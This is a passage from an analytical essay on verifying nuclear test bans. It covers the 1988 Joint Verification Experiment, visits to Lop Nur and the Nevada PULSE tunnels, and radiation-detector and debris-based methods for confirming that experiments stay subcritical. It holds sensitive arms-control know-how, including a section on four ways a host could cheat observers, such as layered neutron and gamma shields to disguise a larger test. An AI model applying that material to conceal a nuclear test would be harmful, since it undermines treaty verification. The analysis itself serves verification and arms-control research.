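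Each side tried to stop the other from learning more than the yield. In Nevada an orange plastic fence surrounded the Soviet trailers, and Americans could enter only by invitation. A second fence, with signs authorising deadly force, protected the cables between the Soviet instruments and the bomb. The hosts could search visitors' belongings. In July Soviet inspectors found tools, wire and samples of soil and rock in crates that three Americans had packed, and the State Department said the three would not return. Troy Wade, a senior Energy Department official at the time of the visits, said both delegations included intelligence agents (Nevada Test Site Oral History Project, *Interview with Troy Wade*, 2004).

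The visitors were allowed to take a good deal home. In June each government gave the other the yields of five past tests, seismic and geological data, and core samples from its own site. Seismologists needed this information to correct the bias, and the United States had never had it for Soviet tests. The treaty's original protocol had promised a similar exchange on ratification, so the delay in ratifying it also delayed the data that could have settled the argument.

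The Nevada explosion, Kearsarge, took place on 17 August 1988, about 615 metres underground. Seven leading Soviet nuclear scientists watched from the control room, 30 miles away, according to Discover's *Testing nuclear weapons is more important than ever*. CORRTEX gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit, while the Soviet seismic estimate was 140. The Soviet news agency TASS ran the story under a headline about an American "violation".

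The chief American negotiator, Paul Robinson, said that the yield was clearly below the threshold and that neither side had a problem with it. His statement was reasonable given the accuracy claimed for CORRTEX. The Reagan administration had said it was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, so a reading of 160 kilotons could mean a true yield anywhere from about 123 to 208 kilotons. But the same reasoning applied to the Soviet tests that Washington had called likely violations.

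The second explosion took place at Semipalatinsk in September, and both teams again measured it. The US government refused to publish the yield of this test or of the five earlier Soviet tests, even though Moscow had given permission. Independent seismologists therefore could not check either government, although the two governments could check each other.

### The verification protocol

The negotiators then attached new verification rules to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974). If one country planned a test above 50 kilotons, the other could use a satellite hole to measure the shock wave, take seismic measurements, or both. For tests above 35 kilotons, it could inspect the site to confirm the host's data on test conditions. If a country conducted no tests above 50 kilotons in a given year, the other could still measure one or two of its largest. A joint group would draw up a schedule for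 each test that the visitors chose to measure.

The US Senate consented unanimously to ratification on 25 September 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December. Russian scientists came to Nevada for a test called Junction in March 1992, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Congress imposed a moratorium on American testing later that year. This left little use for the protocol, because its rights of measurement apply to tests that the host announces, and a government that says it no longer tests announces none.

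### Why it worked

The two governments had already agreed on a limit and the unit for measuring it. They disagreed only about instruments, which they could compare by measuring the same explosion. The nuclear powers have no such agreed limit for very small tests. The American standard requires k to stay below 1, but a visitor's detector would record neutrons or gamma rays, and governments have not agreed how many fissions would show that an experiment had gone supercritical.

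The 1974 treaty also allowed more room for error. Because designers cannot predict a yield exactly, it permitted one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, so a reading of 155 kilotons, just over the limit, could be tolerated. The CTBT has no such allowance. *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024), a study published with the Open Nuclear Network, points out that an experiment could cross the zero-yield threshold by accident. If a host let foreign detectors into the chamber, they might record such an accident, and the visitors might call it cheating.

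The two countries had equal access in 1988. Each let the other's scientists attend and measure one of its nuclear explosions, so both exposed similar secrets and both gained data. The visits also mattered to a treaty that the two governments had signed 14 years earlier and would not ratify until they agreed on how to verify it. The US Senate is not waiting for any measurement before it votes on the CTBT, so a successful visit today would not bring a comparable reward.

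Van der Vink and Paine doubt that verification was the real obstacle. They argue that some American officials liked CORRTEX because it was useless for finding secret tests, since someone has to install it in advance, and because arguing about it would delay a complete ban. With the best estimate of the bias correction, the seismic record was already consistent with Soviet compliance. If they are right, the experiment gave the US government a dignified way to stop accusing the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, without establishing that the Soviet Union had kept to it. A dignified way out is still useful, but a similar experiment on subcritical tests would then work only if Washington, Moscow or Beijing already wanted to end the argument.

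The visits also brought together people who had spent their careers preparing to fight each other. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, said the main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. The laboratories went on to cooperate for more than 20 years. The two governments celebrated the 25th anniversary together in Nevada in 2013. They did not mark the 30th, according to the center's *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*.

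### Americans at Lop Nur

China also opened its test site to Americans, but with no treaty to verify and no agreed measurements. Von Hippel writes that Los Alamos physicists visited Lop Nur ten times between 1990 and 2001, but that figure probably counts all their trips to China. Engelsberg Ideas' *Inside China's dangerous nuclear game* mentions at least ten invitations over the same years for Danny Stillman, the head of intelligence at Los Alamos, to visit China's secret nuclear weapon facilities in general. Coll (2001) counted nine trips by the summer of 1999. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Behind the bamboo curtain* (2020) reports that only six Americans have ever officially visited the test site. A former director of the laboratory went in 1982, and the other five went together in 1990, including Stillman, his deputy Terry Hawkins and the weapon physicist John Hopkins.

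Hopkins counted the diagnostic cables coming out of the test shafts and found about as many as the Americans used. The hosts also took the group along a tunnel to the point where the bomb would go. Hawkins, Hopkins and Stillman were all secretly pacing out its length. The general escorting Hawkins noticed him counting, smiled and offered to tell him the length in metres.

The depth of the shaft mattered because it indicates the size of the tests. According to a Physics Today article by Thomas Reed, a former weapon designer, the Chinese calculated the depth of their vertical shafts in metres as 120 times the cube root of the yield in kilotons. By that rule, a shaft 240 metres deep would suit a test of about 8 kilotons. But depth gives only a rough upper limit on the yield, because the same shaft could also hold a one-pound test or a subcritical experiment.

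Stillman also toured an explosives institute in Sichuan that had six steel containment vessels. Scientists there detonated a few pounds of explosive around heavy metals that stood in for uranium, which no test ban would have prohibited. Three years later, according to declassified US intelligence documents that Chalmers and Wingo cite, a hydronuclear experiment at the same institute went out of control. China broke no treaty, because the CTBT did not yet exist. But a visitor who sees an empty vessel cannot tell whether the next experiment in it will use a substitute metal or nuclear material.

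The hosts were trying to show that their weapons worked. They painted the buildings the night before the Americans arrived, and when the visitors failed to ask the right questions, the hosts hinted at better ones. Hopkins described this as part of deterrence. Reed thought the hosts most likely wanted scientific respect.

The Americans brought home photographs and the names of more than 2,000 Chinese weapon scientists, and Stillman passed what he learned to US intelligence after each trip. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports that the information on the tunnels' geology and depth was later useful to the United States. This makes sense because local rock affects seismic signals, which had been the central issue in the earlier dispute with the Soviet Union.

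China received much less in return. Its scientists were supposed to visit the Nevada site, von Hippel writes, but someone in the Energy Department vetoed the visit after the delegation reached the United States, and the scientists got briefings at Livermore instead. Since then, he adds, China has not been interested in transparency unless the United States goes first. Chinese officials could fairly conclude that they had opened their test site, helped American intelligence and then been refused the same access.

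### The tour of PULSE

Russia gave a much shorter tour in 2003, when it invited the head of the CTBT's preparatory organisation to Novaya Zemlya. He flew over the site by helicopter, heard an explanation of its subcritical experiments and saw a measurement of the general level of gamma radiation. Chalmers and Wingo suggest that the hosts may have used simple detectors of their own. A low reading from the air would show that the site was not badly contaminated, but would reveal nothing about an experiment inside a sealed vessel underground. According to von Hippel, Russia has since refused access until the United States ratifies the treaty.

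The United States invited the organisation's current head to Nevada and three weapon laboratories in 2023. That November it also hosted 13 nongovernmental arms control experts. They went into the PULSE tunnels, where the NNSA described its work, and Lewis also saw P Tunnel, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*. The NNSA later set off the chemical explosion of September 2026 in P Tunnel.

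The visitors could not have watched a subcritical experiment, because the official list has none between September 2021 and May 2024. They could see the size and layout of the laboratory and judge whether it fitted the NNSA's description. Their account would be more credible abroad than an official notice because they did not work for the US government. But a Russian or Chinese weapon designer would have known better which equipment to ask about, and the Russian and Chinese governments had no representative of their own to question afterwards.

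The tour led to some public discussion, including a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, *New confidence-building measures can reduce tensions around subcritical tests*, in which visitors proposed further measures. The tour did not lead to a matching tour of the Russian or Chinese site or settle whether anyone's experiments had gone supercritical.

### What a structured visit contains

Chalmers and Wingo distinguish a confidence-building visit, in which the host tries to show good behaviour, from an inspection, in which the visitors look for bad behaviour. A visit is much easier to arrange because the host can choose what to offer. The CTBT's rules for inspections run to 110 paragraphs, and in 2006 the manual for practising them had 171 pages.

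The host might start by giving visitors a map of the site and letting them check its boundaries from the air. Visitors could then enter buildings and look for drilling equipment, containment vessels and radiation controls. The host could also collect questions in advance, answer them on site and arrange interviews with staff. Inspectors already interview staff under the Chemical Weapons Convention, although the host's representatives are present and can refuse to answer.

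Visitors could learn more from records than from buildings. Chalmers and Wingo suggest showing them the procedures that prevent nuclear material from becoming critical. For a subcritical experiment, the obvious document to show is the safety evaluation that American scientists prepare before each firing. A censored copy might include the maximum value of k that the designers expected. Visitors would still have to take the host's word that the crew had fired the device that the document describes.

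Measurements are harder to agree on because a good detector may reveal too much. Old tests left radioactive material at the sites, and detailed analysis of it could disclose secrets about past weapons. The United States has compared the sensitivity and intrusiveness of several detection technologies but has not published the results.

The inspection exercise in Namibia in November 2026 tested many of these procedures in the field. Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty's preparatory organisation, told Kommersant that Russian experts took part. One group played the inspectors, another played the country under inspection, and others represented the governments that had requested it. The organisers planted physical evidence for the inspectors to find, without using nuclear material. The inspectors also practised keeping an unbroken record of who had handled their data and samples. Floyd said that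 planners working only on paper cannot foresee everything.

Inspectors trained in this way would look for the remains of a much larger test. The treaty lets them search for aftershocks, underground cavities and radioactivity, and Chalmers and Wingo judge that inspectors would very probably find evidence of an explosion above about 100 tons. A one-pound test in a steel vessel would leave no cavity, and the debris would stay in the vessel. The procedure does carry over to subcritical experiments, especially the rules on access and the careful handling of evidence.

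Timing also affects whether a visit helps. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia let American and British officials visit some of its former biological weapon sites, but arbitrarily denied them access to parts of the sites and gave contradictory explanations. Russian officials visited derelict American facilities in return and claimed to have found a "mothballed capability". Both sides came away more suspicious. Britain had better results under the Chemical Weapons Convention when it privately sent written questions to other governments, some of which invited its officials to the facility concerned. Chalmers and Wingo conclude that visits work best early, quietly and with modest aims, because a publicly accused host has to prove a negative.

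In 2024 they thought informal tours might be enough to ease American worries about China, which were then mainly about secrecy. Washington has since publicly accused China of specific explosive tests, so a tour would now have to address those accusations, which is much harder than easing worries about secrecy. They doubted that a tour would be enough for Russia, which already faced such an accusation in 2024.

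### What visitors can learn about subcriticality

A tour can show that a laboratory is suited to subcritical experiments, but it cannot rule out slightly supercritical ones, which need much the same equipment. An unusually strong vessel might raise questions about the size of the explosions planned for it, but chemical explosive could supply most of their energy.

No government appears to have let a rival attend a subcritical experiment. Visitors who attended one could confirm that it took place at the announced time and compare it with the signal on their own seismometers at home. They could not feel or hear whether it had gone supercritical, because the chemical explosion would hide the difference. The host might show them its gamma-ray record, in which a fading chain reaction looks different from a growing one. But the record would come from the host's instruments and would also reveal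 how far the plutonium had compressed, which weapon laboratories have good reason to keep secret.

Visitors with their own detectors could directly test the claim that an experiment is subcritical, as the NNSA proposed to Russia and China in 2023. A planned American experiment produces about 10 billion fissions, while a test with the fission energy of one pound of TNT produces about 60 million billion. A detector would not need to be very precise to tell those apart. Identifying an experiment that had only just exceeded criticality would be harder, and visitors would measure only the experiment the host chose to show.

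## Measuring radiation while an experiment is fired

Visitors who wanted their own readings would have to put detectors in the underground room where the device explodes. The neutrons and gamma rays that escape the device typically carry about 1 million electronvolts of energy each. Jones and von Hippel put the attenuation length of such radiation in rock at about 10 centimetres, so little more than a third of it gets through each 10 centimetres. At that rate, four metres of rock would stop all but about one of the 300 million billion neutrons that leave a large hydronuclear test, and the American tunnels are 300 metres down.

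Other governments have reason to ask for such readings because of the Nevada laboratory's history. It was first called LYNER, for Low-Yield Nuclear Experimental Research, and the United States designed it for hydronuclear tests. The yields of these tests are hard to predict, and the laboratory was built underground partly because a test might release much more energy than planned. After the Energy Department decided to use the laboratory for subcritical experiments instead, Jones and von Hippel calculated how much radiation each kind of test would send into the room and whether a host could disguise one as the other. At the time, the department had not agreed to share any physical data on the question.

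### An upper limit for subcritical experiments

A banned test at the top of the hydronuclear range releases fission energy equal to 4 pounds (1.8 kilograms) of TNT, or 8.4 million joules. Each plutonium fission promptly releases about 185 MeV, so the test needs about 3 × 10¹⁷ fissions. A fission produces about three neutrons and seven gamma rays, but the plutonium and the explosive around it absorb many of them. Jones and von Hippel calculated that about one neutron and one gamma ray escape per fission. They used MCNP, a Los Alamos computer program that follows simulated particles through materials one at a time. At a distance of 2 metres, about 6 × 10¹¹ of each would pass through every square centimetre.

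For the permitted experiment, they wanted a figure that no real experiment would exceed. They modelled a solid 7.5-kilogram ball of weapon-grade plutonium, 4.81 centimetres in radius, inside a 10-centimetre layer of explosive. MCNP gave a multiplication factor k of 1, to within 0.1 percent. They then assumed that k stayed at 1 for a full microsecond, or about 100 generations of neutrons lasting about 10 billionths of a second each.

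This is a conservative assumption because k in a real experiment could not stay just below 1 for so long. It also simplifies the arithmetic, since every chain then produces about 100 fissions.

The total then depends on how many chains start. Plutonium starts a few through spontaneous fission, which happens about 210,000 times a second in 7.5 kilograms, or 0.2 times a microsecond. The chance of a spontaneous fission within one neutron generation of the moment when k reaches 1 is about 0.2 percent. Even then, there would be 100 fissions, which would release less energy than a trillionth of a gram of TNT, and a detector 2 metres away would probably record nothing.

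An external neutron source starts far more fission chains. Jones and von Hippel modelled a source half a metre from the centre of the ball. Such sources fuse deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, and commercial models could release 100 million neutrons in a pulse. At half a metre, only about 230,000 of those neutrons would head towards the plutonium. If each started a chain of 100 fissions, the total would be 23 million fissions. The full simulation gave 15 million, which would release as much energy as about 0.09 micrograms of TNT. At 2 metres, 38 neutrons and 35 gamma rays would pass through each square centimetre.

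A smaller ball with k at 0.8 is more realistic. Each chain then produces 5 fissions instead of 100, and fewer neutrons hit the ball, so the yield falls to about one-fortieth of the upper limit.

The table gives the results for these cases, for a one-gram supercritical test and for two kinds of experiment that use fusion fuel.

| Experiment | Yield (TNT equivalent) | Neutrons per cm² at 2 m | Gamma rays per cm² at 2 m |
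|---|---|---|---|
| Subcritical, no neutron source | under 1 picogram | under 0.0002 | under 0.0002 |
| Subcritical, neutron source, k = 0.8 | 2.3 nanograms | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Upper limit: neutron source, k = 1 for 100 generations | 0.09 micrograms | 38 | 35 |
| Deuterium-tritium implosion, no plutonium | 6 milligrams | 9.2 million | 8.7 million |
| Deuterium-tritium implosion inside plutonium, k = 0.8 | 162 milligrams | 96 million | 67 million |
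| Small hydronuclear test | 1 gram | about 300 million | about 300 million |
| Large hydronuclear test | 1.8 kilograms | about 6 × 10¹¹ | about 6 × 10¹¹ |

The large hydronuclear test releases about 20 billion times as much fission energy as the upper-limit subcritical experiment. An observer could misjudge the distance to the device, or the energy of the particles, by a factor of ten and still easily tell the two apart.

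### Experiments with fusion fuel

The device can also contain deuterium and tritium, which greatly narrows the gap. At a 1992 conference at Chelyabinsk-70, a Russian weapon laboratory, scientists described using explosives to implode deuterium-tritium gas. Their best results were around 10 trillion fusion reactions, which release about as much energy as 6 milligrams of TNT. American weapon laboratories have done similar experiments, and some people argue that these are permitted subcritical experiments.

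A deuterium-tritium implosion without plutonium produces no fission, but it would send about 240,000 times as many neutrons past the detector as the upper-limit subcritical experiment. If the gas were inside a plutonium shell, the fusion neutrons would also start fission chains. Jones and von Hippel calculated a combined yield of 162 milligrams with k at only 0.8, well below critical. They thought a simple device would probably achieve fewer fusion reactions than the elaborate Russian ones, so this estimate is also high.

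A one-gram supercritical test would send only about three times as many neutrons past the detector as that subcritical experiment. A small error in distance, or a thin shield, could account for that difference. If a host planned experiments with fusion fuel, Jones and von Hippel would therefore also search for radioactive fission products afterwards. This search would expose a fission test presented as a pure fusion experiment. It would be less conclusive for fusion fuel inside plutonium, because the permitted experiment also produces fission products.

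### The detectors

Jones and von Hippel proposed plastic scintillators, which give off a flash of light when a neutron or gamma ray deposits energy in them. A photomultiplier tube turns the light into an electric current. The size of the current shows how much radiation energy reached the plastic, and an observer who knows the distance to the experiment and the material in between can calculate the yield.

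Even in the upper-limit subcritical experiment, particles would arrive too fast for the detector to count them one by one. About 3,500 gamma rays would hit a 100-square-centimetre piece of plastic in a microsecond, or roughly one every 0.3 billionths of a second. Each flash lasts about a billionth of a second, so the flashes would overlap. The detector would have to measure the combined current, which Jones and von Hippel estimated at about 0.01 amperes. That is about ten million times the stray current in the tube. But the usual electronic methods of separating neutrons from gamma rays do not work on a combined current.

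Arrival times help a little in telling the kinds of radiation apart. Gamma rays take about 7 billionths of a second to travel 2 metres, 14-MeV neutrons from a fusion source take about 40, and 1-MeV neutrons take about 150. The slowest neutrons take two millionths of a second or more, so a detector that switched off too early would miss them, though they carry little of the energy.

No single detector could cover every yield of interest, from 0.1 micrograms to 10 grams, a hundred-million-fold range. The proposal was to attach several photomultipliers with different settings to the same plastic, perhaps with a silicon photodiode for the strongest signals. Observers could also leave film or metal foil in the room and analyse it after the explosion.

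The smallest yields are difficult to measure in practice. The external neutron source could send about 200 neutrons through each square centimetre at 2 metres, five times as many as the upper-limit experiment, so the detector would need a shield on the side facing the source. The chemical explosion also creates an electromagnetic pulse that can disturb cables and photomultipliers.

The 1997 model has no steel around the device. Gibson writes that the early American experiments took place in single-use alcoves, which crews then sealed and filled with grout. Crews now use steel vessels in a reusable room. A detector could stand outside a six-foot vessel and still be within 2 metres of its centre. The vessel wall would absorb some radiation, but observers could allow for that if the host told them the wall's thickness and let them check it.

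Safety could become an obstacle to these measurements, or an excuse for refusing them. DNFSB's *NNSS Report for January 2026* (2026) cites letters from 2018 and 2024 in which the board raised concerns that heat or an electrical fault could set off the explosive at PULSE. A foreign detector with its own power supply would be one more electrical device near plutonium and explosives. The host would have good reason to inspect it thoroughly, but visitors would then worry that the host had tampered with it.

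### Four ways of cheating

Visitors would have to leave the room before the explosion. If any of the host's staff left after them, the host could interfere with the equipment.

The host might cut the detector's power at the crucial moment, or replace the real signal with a harmless one. A small battery-powered device, like those in many electric clocks, could flag a power cut. To protect the cable, the equipment could send a reference pulse along it about every tenth of a second and sound an alarm if the pulses stopped. These precautions are common in monitoring nuclear material and would probably work here too, though a simple reference pulse offers less protection against a host that can copy it.

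Moving the detector or the experiment so that they are farther apart would also weaken the signal, since a detector ten times as far away receives only a hundredth of the radiation. Jones and von Hippel suggested fixing the detector and its cable inside a rigid pipe. The position of the experiment is harder to guarantee, but seismic sensors in the corridor outside might locate the explosion by comparing when the shock reached each sensor.

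A host could instead use explosives to destroy the detector just before the nuclear part of the test. A steel pipe might protect the detector long enough to record the radiation. Film or foil, which needs no power or cable, would provide a second record that observers could recover from the wreckage.

The most interesting method is to put a shield between the device and the detector. The detector is only 2 metres away, so Jones and von Hippel limited the shield's thickness to 50 centimetres. They calculated how much several materials would reduce the radiation energy from a 4-pound hydronuclear test.

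| Shield, 50 cm thick | Neutron energy reduced by a factor of | Gamma-ray energy reduced by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Lithium hydride | 8,240 | 3.1 |
| Titanium hydride | 43,500 | 31 |
| Steel with some water and boron | 800 | 1,714 |
| Lead | 6.7 | 256 |

Hydrogen slows neutrons so that lithium or boron can absorb them, but light materials let most gamma rays through. Lead stops gamma rays well, but neutrons that hit it produce more gamma rays. The steel mixture is the best compromise and reduces both kinds of radiation about a thousandfold. A host would need to reduce radiation about ten-billionfold to make a 4-pound test look like the upper-limit subcritical experiment.

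A better shield would combine layers that block neutrons with layers that block gamma rays. Jones and von Hippel thought it might reduce the radiation by a factor of about a million, roughly enough to disguise a one-gram test. It might also weaken the radiation from a 4-pound test by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. The remaining radiation would still be far too strong for an ordinary subcritical experiment, but it could pass for that of an experiment with fusion fuel. A host that declared a fusion experiment could therefore hide a much larger test.

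They concluded that a violation equivalent to a gram of TNT or more would be difficult to hide, but that observers might not be able to measure smaller, perhaps prohibited experiments with high confidence. This detection limit would still be useful, because the hydronuclear tests of 1958 to 1961 had yields of up to about a pound and could have exceeded it by a factor of several hundred. But the American standard doesn't allow yields of up to a gram, and a chain reaction can grow briefly while releasing far less than that.

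### Brighter experiments in Nevada

The United States now plans experiments that would each produce about 10 billion fissions, roughly 700 times the 1997 upper limit of about 0.1 micrograms. Anyone who treated that limit as the boundary of the test ban would wrongly call these experiments violations.

The new experiments would release far more energy than the upper-limit case modeled in 1997, even though their chain reaction is further from critical, because they use a stronger burst of neutrons. In the 1997 model, the neutron source directly caused about 150,000 fissions, and each led to a chain of 100. At the planned k of about 0.95, a chain averages only 20. To produce 10 billion fissions, the new experiments would need the source to cause about 500 million directly, more than 3,000 times as many as in the model.

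The laboratories want the extra fissions to get a clear signal. According to *Enhanced Capabilities for Subcritical Experiments (ECSE)*, a Los Alamos presentation (Funk, 2019), the neutron source must start more than 20 million fissions in less than 60 billionths of a second. It must do so at the moment of greatest compression, with a timing uncertainty below 75 billionths of a second. A longer burst would obscure the decay that scientists want to measure. The gamma-ray detector also needs shielding, because scattered neutrons and gamma rays from the walls would blur the signal.

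The laboratories first tried the measurement on stationary objects. Gomez, Koehler and colleagues (2019) recorded the fading of fission gamma rays and neutrons from three subcritical assemblies of highly enriched uranium, with a time resolution of billionths of a second. *NDSE Static Series V & VI Test Results* describes later work in Nevada that used a deuterium-tritium source to measure k precisely in objects with a value near 0.95. Measuring k in an imploding plutonium device is harder because k changes during the measurement and the laboratories get only one attempt.

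A banned experiment is also easier to disguise when permitted ones emit more radiation. At 2 metres, a permitted experiment with 10 billion fissions would send about 20,000 gamma rays through each square centimetre, while a one-gram supercritical test would send about 300 million. To make the banned test look like the permitted experiment, a host would need a shield that weakened the radiation by a factor of 15,000, instead of the roughly eight million needed in 1997. The layered shield that Jones and von Hippel imagined would be enough, but the steel mixture in the table would not.

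Observers can set a new limit if they know how many fissions the neutron source starts. With 500 million starting fissions and the 1997 assumption of 100 generations, the limit would be 50 billion fissions, equivalent to about 0.3 milligrams of TNT. A reading well above that would be strong evidence that the reaction had gone supercritical, but a reading below it would not rule that out. If a single neutron started a chain and k stayed at 1.05 for 100 generations, the reaction would be supercritical but produce only about 2,600 fissions. A planned American experiment would produce almost four million times as many.

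De Troullioud de Lanversin, Fichtlscherer and colleagues reached a similar result by simulation in *Verification technologies for the zero-yield standard*. They found that a test with a yield equivalent to one kilogram of TNT would have to be supercritical. For a one-gram test, inspectors would need to know how many fissions the source had started, which they might estimate by examining the source.

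The neutron source matters so much because some sources are far stronger than a commercial generator. Jones and von Hippel noted that a small, fast research reactor could deliver up to a million times more neutrons in a microsecond. They thought the United States was unlikely to license one for this purpose, but other countries might use one. That would raise their upper limit from 0.09 micrograms to about a tenth of a gram, uncomfortably close to the one-gram violation they thought observers could catch. A host that wanted credit for a low reading would therefore have to disclose its neutron source as well as allow a detector.

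### What the new machines do and cost

PULSE already has Cygnus, which takes X-ray images of the early part of an implosion from two directions. Two new machines will study the later part. ZEUS will use a powerful electric current to squeeze a deuterium-tritium plasma until the plasma releases the burst of neutrons that starts the chain reaction.

The other machine, the long electron accelerator Scorpius, will produce four X-ray pulses, as little as 200 billionths of a second apart, to make a short film of the final stage of implosion. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The machines behind the mission* (2025), the X-rays will also cause fissions directly, which gives a second way to measure how close the plutonium is to critical. The laboratory also says Scorpius will be powerful enough for tests on complete weapon assemblies.

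GAO puts the cost of the three construction projects at about $3.3 billion:

| Project | Estimated cost | Expected completion (fiscal year) | Estimate in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Sources and Detectors, which includes Scorpius | $2.23 billion | 2033 | $1.8 billion, 2030 |
| Tunnels and other underground facilities | $876 million | 2030 | – |
| ZEUS test area | $233 million | 2030 | $50 million to $126 million, 2026 |

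In 2019 Funk expected the first experiment with the new X-ray machine in fiscal year 2025, so the project has slipped by about eight years. The 2030 date for ZEUS is for completing the whole project, about two years after the machine itself should start.

The delays give governments some time to agree on measurements before the brighter experiments begin. Reserving space for a foreign detector and including it in the safety analysis would be easier while engineers are still fitting out the rooms. When the safety board's staff reported in early 2026, ZEUS was still in preliminary safety analysis, and the NNSA's field office had approved the latest revision on 29 December 2025.

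The expense also affects how rivals see each other. Funk's presentation describes the United States as the only major nuclear power that cannot take X-ray images of plutonium late in an implosion. If that is right, Russia and China already have good instruments for subcritical work and less need for the cheaper, slightly supercritical tests that von Hippel had in mind. But Funk was arguing for an expensive programme, and X-ray images do not measure the chain reaction directly.

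### Watching the chain reaction grow or fade

The detectors that Jones and von Hippel proposed would measure how much radiation came out. A more direct test would be whether the chain reaction grows. *Real-time Verification of Very Low-yield Tests With Prompt Gamma-rays Spectrometry* (de Troullioud de Lanversin and Fichtlscherer, 2024) proposes checking this with the gamma rays that fission releases immediately. The chain reaction is supercritical if these gamma rays arrive at an increasing rate, and subcritical if the rate falls.

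The idea follows from the equation for the neutron population, in which α is the rate of growth. Suppose the starting burst has ended and α is −0.01 per billionth of a second. After 100 billionths of a second, the gamma-ray rate falls to about 37 percent of its starting value. If α is +0.01, the rate grows to about 270 percent. These percentages are the same whether the burst started a thousand fissions or a billion, as long as the detector receives enough gamma rays to show the trend. Measuring α therefore avoids the main weakness of judging an experiment by its yield.

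De Troullioud de Lanversin and Fichtlscherer obtained preliminary results by simulating tests at various levels of criticality. They modeled the chain reaction and the path of the gamma rays through the surrounding material with OpenMC, an open-source program that, like MCNP, follows individual particles. The simulations support the principle, and the American work on stationary uranium shows that suitable detectors exist. The method still needs a trial in a real implosion, where the explosive, the vessel and the X-ray machines all affect the signal.

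The timing of the neutron source would be the most likely cause of error. If the source keeps running while the explosive compresses the plutonium, the gamma-ray rate can rise even though k stays below 1. With a steady source, an increase in k from 0.8 to 0.95 raises the rate about fourfold, because the average chain grows from 5 fissions to 20. Observers would therefore have to use only the data from after the neutron burst ends. They would also need to know when the X-ray machines fire, since an X-ray flash could look like a sudden rise in fission.

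A host could exploit this by sending in the neutrons late. If k rose above 1 for a moment and then dropped before the burst arrived, the detector would record only a fading reaction. It is doubtful whether this would break the American standard, because with almost no neutrons present at the peak, there might have been no chain reaction to ban. To rule out a late burst, observers would need their own evidence of when the plutonium was most compressed, which the host would be reluctant to give them.

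Shielding would be less useful against this method. A uniform shield weakens the signal without turning a rise into a fall, so the host would have to block nearly all the gamma rays. Observers could treat a missing signal as a failed measurement if the host had promised a minimum number of fissions. Neutrons that strike the shield and walls would still produce late gamma rays, which could blur the curve.

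The greatest difficulty is that weapon designers can use the same curve to work out how far the plutonium compressed. Funk compares the measurement to the "reaction history" that scientists recorded in full underground nuclear tests, and says plutonium's compressibility is important for plans to extend the life of warheads, including the reuse of old plutonium parts. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues note that unclassified publications rarely detail how α changes during a very small test. A Russian or Chinese observer with the full record would get free some of the data that the United States is spending $3.3 billion to collect.

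Even the simpler detectors of 1997 could reveal this information. Jones and von Hippel suggested recording the detectors' current with a digital oscilloscope that takes a reading every quarter of a billionth of a second, which is fast enough to follow the reaction as it fades. If observers needed only the total radiation, the host could insist on a slower instrument that records just that total. Film or foil would do the same without electronics.

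The real-time method needs the fast record, at least for a moment. The two sides could seal the detector in a box that displays only "rising" or "falling" and then erases the data. The host would want to be sure that the box kept no hidden copy, and the visitors that the host had not fixed the answer, so they might build two identical boxes, choose one at random for the experiment and take the other apart. They could instead examine the debris weeks later, when the fast signal is gone, but the debris contains no direct trace of whether α rose above zero.

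## Examining the containment vessel afterwards

If inspectors examine the steel vessel weeks after the firing, nobody has to place a foreign detector beside live explosive. Physicists can still use the radioactive debris to estimate how many fissions took place.

### What the explosion leaves behind

The explosion scatters the plutonium over the inside of the vessel, along with fission products, the lighter atoms that form when plutonium nuclei split. Many of these are radioactive, such as zirconium-95 and ruthenium-106. Neutrons that escape the plutonium also hit the steel, where some atoms absorb one and become radioactive too. For example, ordinary cobalt, a common impurity in steel, turns into cobalt-60. The more fissions there are, the more radioactive atoms end up in the debris and the steel.

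Each radioactive isotope emits gamma rays at its own set of energies. Many of these gamma rays pass through several centimetres of steel, so inspectors can measure them without opening the vessel. They usually use a detector made from a crystal of high-purity germanium. A gamma ray that stops in the crystal frees electric charge in proportion to its energy, and electronics sort the resulting pulses by size. This produces a spectrum, a graph of how many gamma rays arrived at each energy, with a narrow peak, or line, at each energy that an isotope emits. The debris emits dozens of lines close together, so inspectors need germanium's ability to separate lines as little as about one kiloelectronvolt (keV) apart.

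Jones and von Hippel estimated in 1997 how small a yield such a detector could find. They imagined a test that released as much fission energy as one milligram of TNT and spread its debris evenly over 100 square metres of floor and ceiling. They based their estimate on iodine-131, which makes up about 3.9 percent of the fission products and emits gamma rays at 364 keV. A day after the test, about 46 of these gamma rays would cross each square metre every second, against a natural background of about 80 at nearby energies. A small detector could distinguish that signal from random variation in the background in under an hour.

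Their example had no steel vessel in the way. Iodine-131 also has a half-life of only 8 days, so about 7 percent is left after a month and practically none after a year. Inspectors who arrive later need to measure longer-lived isotopes.

The general technique works on debris from much larger explosions. *Nuclear forensics using gamma-ray spectroscopy* (2016) reports that a research group used it to determine the yield of Trinity, the first nuclear explosion, about seventy years later. But Trinity released about 20 billion times as much energy as a gram of TNT.

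### From a spectrum to a yield

As before, α is the rate at which the number of neutrons N grows or shrinks, with dN/dt = α(t) N(t), and the fission yield Y is approximately

Y = E × F₀ × ∫₀ᵀ exp( ∫₀ᵗ α(t′) dt′ ) dt

where E is the energy of one fission, F₀ is the rate of fission that the starting neutrons cause, and T is the time at which the plutonium has expanded so far that the reaction has effectively stopped.

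Inspectors cannot read α from the debris, but they can estimate Y by comparing a fission product's line with a line from plutonium-239. If the fission products and the plutonium landed in the same places, it no longer matters much where that was. In their 2026 study, de Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues write the ratio as

R = (λᵢ Iᵢ / λₚ Iₚ) × S × D × (r_pre + r_test)

- λ is an isotope's decay constant, the fraction of its atoms that decay each second, and I is the share of decays that produce the chosen line. The subscript i stands for the fission product and p for plutonium-239.
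- S compares how well the two lines get through the steel and other material. It is the fraction of the fission product's gamma rays that pass, divided by the same fraction for plutonium.
- D accounts for the decay of the fission product between the test and the measurement.
- r_pre is the number of atoms of the fission product, per atom of plutonium-239, that were there before the test.
- r_test is the number that the test added, again per atom of plutonium-239.

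The yield comes in through the last term:

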